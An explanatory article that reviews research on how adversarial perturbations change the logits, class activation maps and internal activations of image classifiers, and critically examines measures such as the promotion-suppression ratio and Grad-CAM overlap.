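# What adversarial perturbations do to activations and attention inside neural networks

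## What is an adversarial example, and how can one look inside a network it fools?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The input is usually a photograph. An image classifier passes the brightness values of the pixels through a series of layers to produce one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. An attacker who can compute how the logits depend on the pixels can add a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to a picture of a dog so that "bullfrog" gets the highest logit, while a person comparing the two pictures notices no difference.

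*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of adversarial examples to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues, from computer security, showed that an attacker could get malicious inputs past a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name.

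The correct answer must stay the same, because anyone can change a classifier's output by painting a different animal. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. Let *f* be the network, *h* the judgement of a human observer, *x* the original image and *z* an altered image within a fixed distance of *x*. Then *z* is adversarial if *f(z)* ≠ *h(z)* = *f(x)*, meaning that the network changes its answer while a human would still give the original one.

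### Limits, patches and targets

Most research limits the size of the perturbation, and what the limit allows depends on how one measures size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change.

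The usual limits come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists them as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes) and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equally strict, since moving all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit.

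In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within one small region of the image. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) define the attack as a search for the patch that does most to make the network misclassify the image when pasted at a given location. They do not require the patch to be hard to see. A 16-by-16-pixel patch covers about 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image, the input size of many ImageNet classifiers.

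Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For example, in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) made a network classify a "Japanese spaniel" as a "bullfrog". The goal affects what one should expect to find inside the network, because a targeted attack has to raise the chosen class's logit above all the others, whereas an untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is closest.

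### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method. It needs a quantity to raise, and the error itself will not do, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment the answer changes and is flat everywhere else. PGD therefore works on a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The gradient of this loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise it. PGD moves every value by one small fixed step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, recomputes the gradient for the new image and repeats. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write one step as

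$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x*<sup>(t)</sup> is the image after *t* steps, *y* the true label, *L* the loss, α the step size and *S* the set of permitted images. Π<sub>S</sub> is the projection that pulls the image back into *S*. A targeted attack replaces *y* with the desired class and subtracts the step. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Ten steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 20/255, but the projection holds the change to 8/255. The same procedure finds patches when only the pixels inside the patch can change and they can take any brightness.

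PGD can find an adversarial example, but its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore tends to be too high, and it drops under stronger attacks. One network examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) had a robust accuracy of 46.5% under a hundred steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that most of the field now uses. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists a defence from 2020 that scored 18.50% against AutoAttack and 7.40% when evaluators combined a single restart of one component attack with 30 restarts of another.

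The main defence is adversarial training, which uses PGD to perturb the training images as training proceeds and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. It is also slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates of 3 to 30 times the training time of an ordinary network.

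A network that resists attack may still classify images differently from people, since robust accuracy measures only how stable its answers are near ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time, while the majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice in at least 85% of cases. Part of that result follows from the design, because when two classifiers disagree over two options, exactly one of them matches whatever the person picks. Seventeen other robust models offer a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, and participants agreed with one another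 81.3% of the time.

### A linear unit with 150,528 inputs

Changes too small to see can add up, for example in a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products. Suppose its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker moves every input value by 1/255, a single brightness step.

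If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01/255 to the output, for a total of 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and comes to √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The first pattern moves the output about 388 times as far, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

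This explains why a network can withstand random noise and still fail on a perturbation of the same size. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. In the linear unit, this is because a random pattern has almost no chance of matching 150,528 signs. The example also explains why PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack on a linear unit pushes every input as far as the limit allows, however small its weight.

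It leaves much open about deep networks. Whether a shift of 5.9 changes the answer depends on the margin, the lead of the highest logit over the runner-up. Deep networks also have many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the logits, and their trained weights vary in size. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56 (a convolutional network with 56 layers) classifying one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance spread evenly over the image is about a third of one brightness step per value. They also plot a network whose layers they constrain so that no change can grow as it passes through. That network's answer for the same image cannot change within a distance of 0.24. Both networks have the same number of inputs, so that number cannot be the whole explanation, and what training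 does to the weights must matter too.

Szegedy and colleagues already had a partial answer. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and the product of these constants is an upper bound on how much the whole network can magnify a perturbation. In ordinary networks this bound is very large, and Brau and colleagues caution that it usually far overestimates the actual magnification. It also doesn't show which units carry the error in a particular image, or why training produces directions that an attacker can exploit. One possible explanation for these directions is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap.

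### What there is to look at inside

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a feature map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each map is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. The next layer's filters take all these channels as input. Channels near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and later channels to textures and parts of objects. A typical network averages each of its last channels over the whole image and computes every logit as a weighted sum of these averages, so one channel can raise one class's logit and lower another's. Because this last step is a sum, researchers can trace a logit back to the channels and positions that produced it. For instance, a class activation map is a heat map of the regions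 that contribute most to a class's logit.

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are lists of numbers, rather than with sliding filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 tokens. Many designs add a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. It collects information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers, and the network computes the logits from its final state. In a language model, each token represents a word or piece of a word.

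Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. From each token the layer computes three vectors. The query and the key determine which tokens exchange information, and the value is the content that passes between them. In the notation of Lovisotto and colleagues, slightly simplified, a layer with tokens *X* computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) XW_V$$

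The rows of *X* are the tokens. The learned matrices *W*<sub>Q</sub>, *W*<sub>K</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub> produce the queries, keys and values. The length of a key is *d*<sub>k</sub>. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for that pair of tokens. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row of scores into attention weights that sum to one. The weight of token *j* in row *i* is the share of token *i*'s update that comes from token *j*. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

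The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. With 197 tokens and equal scores, every token has a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's score is 5.3 above the rest, it gets half of the total weight, and if it is 10 above, it gets 99%.

A perturbation can thus affect a transformer by changing the values, which carry the content that tokens pass on, or by changing the queries and keys, which determine where that content comes from. The linear unit allows only something like the first, because its weights do not change with the input. In attention, the mixing weights depend on the input. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that no single number limits how much it can magnify a change across all possible inputs.

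### Three kinds of evidence

Anyone with a network's weights can record every activation and attention weight while it processes a clean image and then the perturbed version. The conclusions these recordings support depend on how researchers use them. Studies of fooled networks offer three kinds of evidence: maps or measurements, correlations across many inputs, and interventions.

A map or measurement shows a difference between the clean run and the attacked run. Xu and colleagues, for example, took a photograph of a badger and an attacked version that the network classified as a "computer", and drew class activation maps of each image for both labels. Pictures like these show where something changed and often suggest an explanation, but they cannot confirm it. A perturbation that touches every pixel alters nearly every downstream activation to some extent, and many of those changes may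 have nothing to do with the error. Authors also choose which pictures to print, so the published ones may not be typical.

Measuring correlations across many examples guards against relying on hand-picked images. Xu and colleagues did this with 5,000 adversarial examples from four attacks on two networks. They divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and compared the strength of the perturbation in each square with the change in the logits when they removed it from that square alone. The two correlated more strongly for attacks that concentrate their changes in a few places than for a sign-based attack that changes every pixel, so a finding of this sort may hold for one attack and be much weaker for another. A correlation can also result from a hidden common cause. Huang and colleagues found that, among robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones have internal activations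 slightly more like those of diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). Some of the strongest classifiers train on images from diffusion models, which could produce both the resemblance and the robustness. Huang and colleagues then trained classifiers to increase the resemblance, and robust accuracy rose by between 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation.

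In an intervention, a researcher changes a quantity inside the network and checks whether the output changes. For example, they can put an activation from the clean run into the attacked run and see whether the right answer returns, or do the reverse and see whether the error appears. Xu and colleagues ran a related experiment on the input, removing the perturbation square by square. This identifies the pixels that matter, but not the channels that carry their effect. Huang and colleagues intervened inside the network, on the activations just before the logits. They kept only the few directions along which these activations vary most and had the network classify from those. On clean images, accuracy rose towards its normal level as they kept more directions. On attacked images it rose and then fell, which suggests that much of the perturbation's effect comes through the directions along which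 the activations vary less. In the plainest of their four adversarially trained networks, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 9 directions, while clean accuracy needed 14 to come within 1% of normal. In the network with both of their additions to training, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 23 directions, while clean accuracy needed only 15.

Intervening on an activation can mislead, because forcing it to a value it never takes in normal use may disrupt the network whether or not the activation contributed to the original error. A convincing experiment therefore also changes other, randomly chosen units by a similar amount for comparison.

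### How robust are the best classifiers in 2026?

The best adversarially trained image classifiers still get more than a quarter of attacked test images wrong. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, at the 8/255 limit, an ordinary network falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0%, while the leading network, from 2024, keeps 73.71%. Stalder and colleagues report a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best with a network that adds random noise to each image and then filters it. Attacks that allow for the randomness weaken such defences, and the accuracy of one of their smaller networks fell from 67.24% to 62.36%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. The ImageNet record appears to be 71.0% at 4/255, which Wang and colleagues reached in 2024 with a billion-parameter transformer. Huang and colleagues reached about 56% in 2026 with much smaller networks. Robust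 networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel puts the average loss for robust ImageNet models at 8.5 points against ordinary networks of the same architecture.

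## Do perturbations suppress the right answer or promote the wrong one?

A network changes its answer when a wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's. An attack can cause this by lowering the true class's logit, raising the wrong class's logit, or both. Xu and colleagues use "suppression" for a fall in the true class's logit and "promotion" for a rise in the target class's logit. They proposed a way to measure how much each part of a perturbation contributes to suppression and to promotion.

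The mix of suppression and promotion depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 12 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 1 for "frog". An untargeted attack can succeed just by lowering "dog" below 9. A targeted attack that has to produce "frog" can't succeed by suppressing "dog" alone, because "cat" would then win. It also has to raise "frog" relative to "cat", and on ImageNet the target has to beat 998 classes besides the original one. Xu and colleagues measured targeted attacks, so some promotion was certain in advance. The open questions were how much suppression accompanies it and where in the image each effect arises.

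### Removing the perturbation one square at a time

The measure comes from the experiment in which Xu and colleagues removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13-pixel square at a time. For each of the 529 squares in an image of 299 by 299 pixels, they recorded two changes:

$$d_{0} = Z(x' - \delta_i)_{t_0} - Z(x')_{t_0} \qquad d_{t} = Z(x')_{t} - Z(x' - \delta_i)_{t}$$

Here *x′* is the attacked image, δ<sub>i</sub> the part of the perturbation inside square *i*, *Z* the logit, *t*<sub>0</sub> the true class and *t* the target. So *d*<sub>0</sub> is how far the true class recovers without that square's perturbation, and *d*<sub>t</sub> is how far the target falls. The promotion-suppression ratio compares them on a logarithmic scale:

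$$r = \log_2\left(\frac{d_t}{d_0}\right)$$

If removing one square's perturbation raises the true class's logit by 0.5 and lowers the target's by 2, then *d*<sub>t</sub>/*d*<sub>0</sub> is 4 and *r* is 2. Xu and colleagues call a square promotion-dominated if *r* is above 1, meaning that its perturbation raises the target's logit more than twice as much as it lowers the true class's. They call it suppression-dominated if *r* is below −1, and balanced if *r* is in between. They chose these thresholds to make the pictures easy to read. They measure how much the square matters by the sum of *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>t</sub>, which is 2.5 here.

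A logarithm needs positive numbers, so Xu and colleagues replace any negative or tiny *d*<sub>0</sub> or *d*<sub>t</sub> with a small positive constant. This can give a square an extreme ratio even when its effect is small. If the constant were 0.001, a square with *d*<sub>0</sub> at that floor and a *d*<sub>t</sub> of 0.016 would have a ratio of 4, more extreme than that of the square in the example above, with less than a hundredth of its effect. They limit the problem by leaving the least important squares out of their pictures.

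They tested four attacks on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. IFGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method, takes the same sign-based steps as PGD. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack looks for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that produces the target class. EAD adds a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and so leaves many pixel values unchanged. StrAttack penalises changes to additional squares of pixels, which concentrates the perturbation in a few of them.

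In the C&W example that turns a badger into a "computer", most squares mainly promote "computer". When the same attack turns a Japanese spaniel into a "bullfrog", the squares that mainly suppress the true class lie on the dog's face. Changing the target to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer" changes the squares that mainly promote the target. In a photograph of a hamster and a cup, where the target is "cup", the attack suppresses the true class at the hamster and promotes the target at the cup. When the true class and the target rely on the same region, as in several photographs of bald eagles that the attack turns into a "hen", the squares on the bird suppress and promote about equally.

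These are individual pictures. Xu and colleagues do not report how many squares of each of the three types appear across their 5,000 adversarial examples, so they do not establish which effect is larger in general. Their statistics on the full set describe the strength and location of the perturbation.

### Class activation maps and the interpretability score

To compare locations, they used class activation maps. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced these for networks whose logits are weighted sums of channel averages. The map comes from taking the weighted sum at each position first and averaging afterwards. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write it, the logit of class *c* is

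$$S^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

where *A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the activation of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), *w*<sup>c</sup><sub>k</sub> is the weight of that channel for class *c*, and *N* is the number of positions. The inner sum gives one number per position, and these numbers form the map. Its average over all positions is therefore the class's logit, apart from any constant that the last layer adds.

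In Xu and colleagues' four maps for the badger, the strongest region of the "badger" map faded under attack and the "computer" map grew stronger. The equation means that something like this had to happen, because an attack that lowers the "badger" logit by 5 also lowers the "badger" map by 5 on average. The maps add information about where the losses and gains occur.

The interpretability score measures how well a perturbation's location matches a map. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced it together with StrAttack. They mark the strongest part of the map and divide the L2 norm of the perturbation inside that part by the L2 norm of the whole perturbation:

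$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

*B* is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and ∘ multiplies *B* and the perturbation position by position. A score of 1 means the entire perturbation lies inside the region. In the 2019 paper, the region is the top 30% of the map. A perturbation with the same strength everywhere would then score √0.3, or about 0.55, so the baseline for comparison is 0.55 rather than zero. Over 500 ImageNet examples in the 2018 paper, the C&W attack averaged 0.65 and StrAttack 0.77. If the marked regions there also covered 30% of the image, that 30% held roughly 42% of the squared changes for C&W and 59% for StrAttack.

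For the 5,000 examples from 2019, Xu and colleagues computed the score against both the true class's map on the clean image and the target's map on the attacked image. StrAttack had the best match and IFGSM the worst in both cases, and two other methods of drawing the maps gave similar results. They attribute IFGSM's poor match to its sign-based steps, which change every pixel. But the C&W attack changes slightly more of the 268,203 values in an image (268,117 on average, against 266,031 for IFGSM on ResNet-101). IFGSM spreads its changes more evenly, with an average change about a quarter of its largest, compared with about a fortieth for C&W. An L-infinity limit caps only the largest change, so, as with the linear unit, an attack can alter pixels that hardly matter without reducing how much it can change the others. The score may therefore reflect the attacker's size limit more than how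 the network goes wrong.

A score could also be high simply because the map and the perturbation both concentrate on the main object in the photograph, without any closer connection between them. Comparing the perturbation with the map of an unrelated class would test this, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Running the attack again in fewer places

Xu and colleagues also ran two tests in which they restricted the attack to part of the image. For one, they discarded the least important squares, up to 30% of the total importance, and ran each attack again with changes allowed only in the remaining squares. On ResNet-101 the C&W attack then changed 21,103 values instead of 268,117, about as many as 42 whole squares contain, and still succeeded every time. These are the averages for ResNet-101 before and after the restriction:

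| Attack | Values changed | L1 norm | L2 norm | Largest change (L-infinity) | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 → 61,055 | 1,122.56 → 176.08 | 2.625 → 1.87 | 0.017 → 0.035 | 96.7% |
| C&W | 268,117 → 21,103 | 183.65 → 134.26 | 0.697 → 0.727 | 0.028 → 0.029 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 → 20,147 | 42.57 → 63.28 | 1.520 → 1.233 | 0.234 → 0.096 | 100% |
| StrAttack | 30,823 → 18,744 | 119.76 → 110.54 | 1.250 → 1.132 | 0.105 → 0.087 | 100% |

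Xu and colleagues conclude that an attack can do as well with far fewer changes and no increase in perturbation strength. Their results fully support this only for StrAttack. When the other attacks were restricted to fewer changes, their perturbations grew stronger. IFGSM's largest change doubled, and EAD's L1 norm rose by about half. The increases for the C&W attack were small. Its L2 norm, which it tries to minimise, rose by 4%, and its largest change rose slightly. The same norms grew on Inception-v3. The drop in the number of changed values is still striking.

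The faint changes that were discarded had still mattered a great deal in the original perturbation. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest changes from C&W examples without rerunning the attack, keeping as many values as StrAttack changes, and only 6.7% of the examples still fooled the network. When the attack ran again inside the remaining squares, it could find a new perturbation that made up for the loss.

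Changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a network when each change can be large. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) fooled ResNet-152 on every test image by changing about 98 pixels when any wrong answer counted as success, and about 396 when the target was the class the network rated least likely. Xu and colleagues do not report rerunning the C&W attack in 42 randomly chosen squares, which would show how much the choice of squares matters.

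The other test allowed changes only in the top 30% of the true class's map. In the printed example, where StrAttack turns a flatworm into a "knot", this restriction raised the largest L2 norm in any one square from 0.25 to 1.2. Xu and colleagues explain that the attack has to promote "knot" as well as suppress "flatworm", and that the region supporting "knot" lies elsewhere. This is plausible and fits their finding that promotion-dominated squares move with the target, but the example is a single image. Confining an attack to any 30% of the picture would probably make it stronger there, so a fair comparison would use another region of the same size.

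### Problems with the ratio

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the answer. It can change the promotion-suppression ratio, however. Take the square with a *d*<sub>0</sub> of 0.5 and a *d*<sub>t</sub> of 2, and suppose that removing its perturbation had also raised all thousand logits by a further 1.5. Then *d*<sub>0</sub> would be 2, *d*<sub>t</sub> would be 0.5, and the ratio would go from 2 to −2. The square would change from promotion-dominated to suppression-dominated, even though the effect on the probabilities would be the same and *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>t</sub> would still add up to 2.5.

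One can build such a case without changing the image. Subtracting the same set of weights from every class in the last layer changes the network's ratios and class activation maps but leaves its probabilities the same for every input. The original and modified networks therefore have the same cross-entropy loss, so which one training produces is partly accidental. Measuring each logit relative to the average of all classes would remove the ambiguity. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) takes a related approach to maps, building them from the network's full decision instead of a single class's logit.

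The attacks' own objective raises a different difficulty. C&W, EAD and StrAttack all minimise a loss proportional to

$$\max\left\{\max_{j \neq t} Z(x')_j - Z(x')_t,\; -1\right\}$$

which is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, until the target is ahead by 1. Raising the target by one unit counts for as much as lowering its strongest rival by one unit. At the start the rival is normally the true class, so the loss rewards promotion and suppression equally. Once the true class has fallen behind some other class, suppressing it further earns nothing, while promoting the target still does. Both effects should therefore appear in any successful example, with some tilt towards promotion, and finding them mostly confirms that the optimiser did its job.

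Removing one square at a time can also give misleading results when squares work together, because in a deep network, unlike a linear one, a square's effect can depend on the others. If either of two squares is enough to push some unit past a threshold, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though together they cause the error. If the unit needs both squares, removing either one restores the right answer, so each looks responsible for the whole effect. The 6.7% survival rate after deleting small changes suggests that joint effects of some kind are common, and removing random groups of squares would be one way to find them.

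Finally, suppression and promotion may both result from a single change inside the network. Suppose that a square's perturbation raises the average of one channel by 1, and that this channel has a weight of 2 for the target and −0.5 for the true class. The target's logit rises by 2 and the true class's falls by 0.5, as in the example with a ratio of 2. Here the ratio depends only on the channel's two weights. Xu and colleagues also examined individual channels, but the ratio alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which separate channels produce the two effects.

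### Which logit moves most in practice?

The ratio study lacks a count over many images, but Xuan, Zhu and Li (2023) provide one for CIFAR-10 in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*. They compared logits before and after successful attacks and found that the true class's logit fell further than any other in 99.69% of them. They also described three patterns. In the first, the true class's logit falls and the wrong class's rises. In the second, the true class's logit falls a long way while the wrong class's stays level or drops a little. In the third, which they call rare, the wrong class's logit rises a long way and the true class's does not fall.

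The objection about common shifts does not apply to this result, because adding the same number to every logit does not change which one fell most. Xuan and colleagues also note that the classes not involved in the error barely moved, so on these networks the true class did drop relative to those classes.

The attack's objective again explains part of the finding. When an untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy loss, a small decrease in the true class's logit increases the loss in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the true class's probability. A small increase in a wrong class's logit increases the loss in proportion to that class's own probability, and the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*. The attack therefore pushes the true class's logit down as strongly as it pushes all the wrong classes' logits up combined. When several wrong classes are plausible, none is pushed as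 strongly as the true class.

Xuan and colleagues then used this pattern to classify attacked images. They trained a second network to clean the images and, instead of choosing the class with the highest logit after cleaning, chose the class whose logit had risen most. Compared with cleaning alone, this rule raised accuracy from 18% to 70% under a 20-step PGD attack and from 55% to 78% under AutoAttack. The rule can only work this well if cleaning mainly restores what the true class had lost. It often identifies the right class even when that class still doesn't have the highest logit. However, an attacker who knew the rule could target it directly, so these results don't prove that it is a reliable defence.

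The evidence suggests that the mix of suppression and promotion varies with the attack's goal. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, suppression is almost universal, usually together with some promotion. Targeted attacks on ImageNet need promotion. The published examples also contain suppression, but nobody seems to have counted the proportions.

### Do maps move because the network is wrong?

Several studies of convolutional networks call heat maps like these attention maps, though they are unrelated to a transformer's attention weights. Most of the studies use Grad-CAM, which extends class activation maps to convolutional networks with other kinds of final layers. It replaces the last layer's weights with the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to each channel, and it sets negative values in the finished map to zero.

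The largest of these studies is *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, by Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018). They attacked each of the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception-v3 classified correctly, using a single sign-based step towards the image's least likely class. The attack succeeded on 74.1% of them. They then used Grad-CAM, which gives an 8-by-8 grid of cells for this network, to compare the five strongest cells before and after the attack. They measured overlap as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.393 for successful attacks and 0.574 for failed ones.

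These averages mean that about 2.8 of the five cells stay the same when the attack succeeds and about 3.6 when it fails. Two random sets of five cells would share 0.4 on average. A successful attack therefore moves the map further than a failed attack of the same size, but both move it, and even the successful attack leaves much of it in place.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the attack step. Between the second and third rounds, the success rate rose only from 96.8% to 98.1%, but the overlap for successful attacks fell from 0.277 to 0.209. The map kept moving after almost all the errors had occurred, so its movement depends on the size of the perturbation as well as on whether the answer is wrong.

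Face recognition gives clearer evidence that maps can move without an error. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022), Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues attacked five convolutional networks with single steps of increasing size and measured how much the maps changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the smallest step size, 0.01, ResNet-50's accuracy did not fall, but its maps already differed by an average of 0.128. At 0.1, its accuracy was about 20 points below normal and the average difference was 0.292. Xception's maps went through more than half of their eventual change before its accuracy fell at all. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because the regions they use shift, but the measurements fit better with a shift that accompanies any perturbation and grows with its size. The paper does not report how far random noise of the same size would move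 the maps.

The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. On a photograph of a mountain bike, Inception-v3's class activation map covered the bicycle, but after attacks towards "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat", it covered a different region each time. Nearly 90% of the pixel movement was on the bicycle whatever the target, and only the direction of movement changed. This complicates the idea that an attack promotes its target by perturbing the region where the target's map is strong, because the map moved while the perturbation stayed in roughly the same place.

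Xiao and colleagues also attacked a picture of a cinema so that the network answered "missile". The map shrank from the tower and the building to the tower alone. When they gave the same images to an adversarially trained network, two of the three attacks failed, and for those two the map included the building again. The third attack still produced "missile", with the map on the tower. The map follows the answer closely in this example, but Xiao and colleagues judged a handful of maps by eye.

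Pictures of this kind are still common. *STROKE* (2026), which fools ResNet-50 by covering about 2% of an image's pixels, reports that the maps "often shift". It compares the clean image's map with the attacked image's map for the new, wrong class. Maps for two classes usually differ even on the same unaltered photograph, so this comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of switching classes. The four-map layout that Xu and colleagues used for the badger separates the two effects.

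Grad-CAM maps for a fixed class can still locate the object after an attack has changed the network's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16, an older convolutional network, assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Yet the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still picked out the two animals, so a network can keep information about where the dog is while giving a confidently wrong answer. The probability of "boxer" could fall this far without any suppression of its logit if the logit for "airliner" rose to 46 above it. The map doesn't rule out suppression either, because it could keep the same shape even if "boxer" lost much of its logit, since each map is usually rescaled before it is displayed.

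### Has anyone repeated this on transformers?

Heshmati and colleagues address this question only in part. They include a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, alongside convolutional networks, and use a version of the interpretability score in which the marked region contains the pixels whose changes would most help the target class and hurt the true class. But they use the score to compare attacks, and it does not separate suppression from promotion.

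Heat maps are harder to carry over to transformers. In a convolutional network, each position in the last channels corresponds to a part of the image, so those channels are the obvious place to compute a Grad-CAM map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six possible places inside a transformer block, including the tokens that enter the block, the attention weights and the output of each attention head, and the choice changes what the map means. Attention also mixes information between tokens at every layer, so a token late in the network may contain information about much more than its own square of the image. Among 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers, Wall and colleagues found that most do not fully explain how they made their maps. This makes it hard to compare changes in those maps under attack with the overlaps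 that Wu and colleagues measured. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that attackers can also target the maps themselves, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The promotion-suppression ratio avoids these difficulties because it needs only an attacked image, the original image and the logits. On a vision transformer, the squares could be the 16-by-16-pixel patches that become tokens, but nobody appears to have published the ratio for such a model.

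## What happens when particular activations are switched off?

If an attack works through a few channels, switching those channels off should restore the right answer. Researchers test this by setting chosen activations to zero while the network processes attacked images. Switching off ten channels in a convolutional network protected nearly a fifth of the test images from one attack, but zeroing four values in a small vision transformer made it much easier to fool. The effect depends heavily on which activations the researchers remove and whether the attacker can adapt to the change.

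### Which channels change most under attack?

Xu and colleagues chose their ten channels with the help of network dissection, a method from 2017 for checking whether a channel responds to something that people have a word for. It uses Broden, a collection of images whose pixels carry labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. To test a channel for lamps, one runs the images through the network, enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of each image, and marks the positions where its activation is in the top 5% for the whole collection. The score is the overlap between these positions and the ones labelled "lamp":

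$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the marked region for channel *k* in image *x*, and *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the region labelled with concept *c*. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Xu and colleagues call a channel a concept detector if its best score is above 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach this low threshold when they share about 8% of their area, so a "lamp" channel may respond to many things besides lamps.

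They then attacked the Broden images with untargeted PGD and measured how much each channel's marked region changed:

$$v(k)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert M_k(x)-M_k(x')\rVert_2\right]$$

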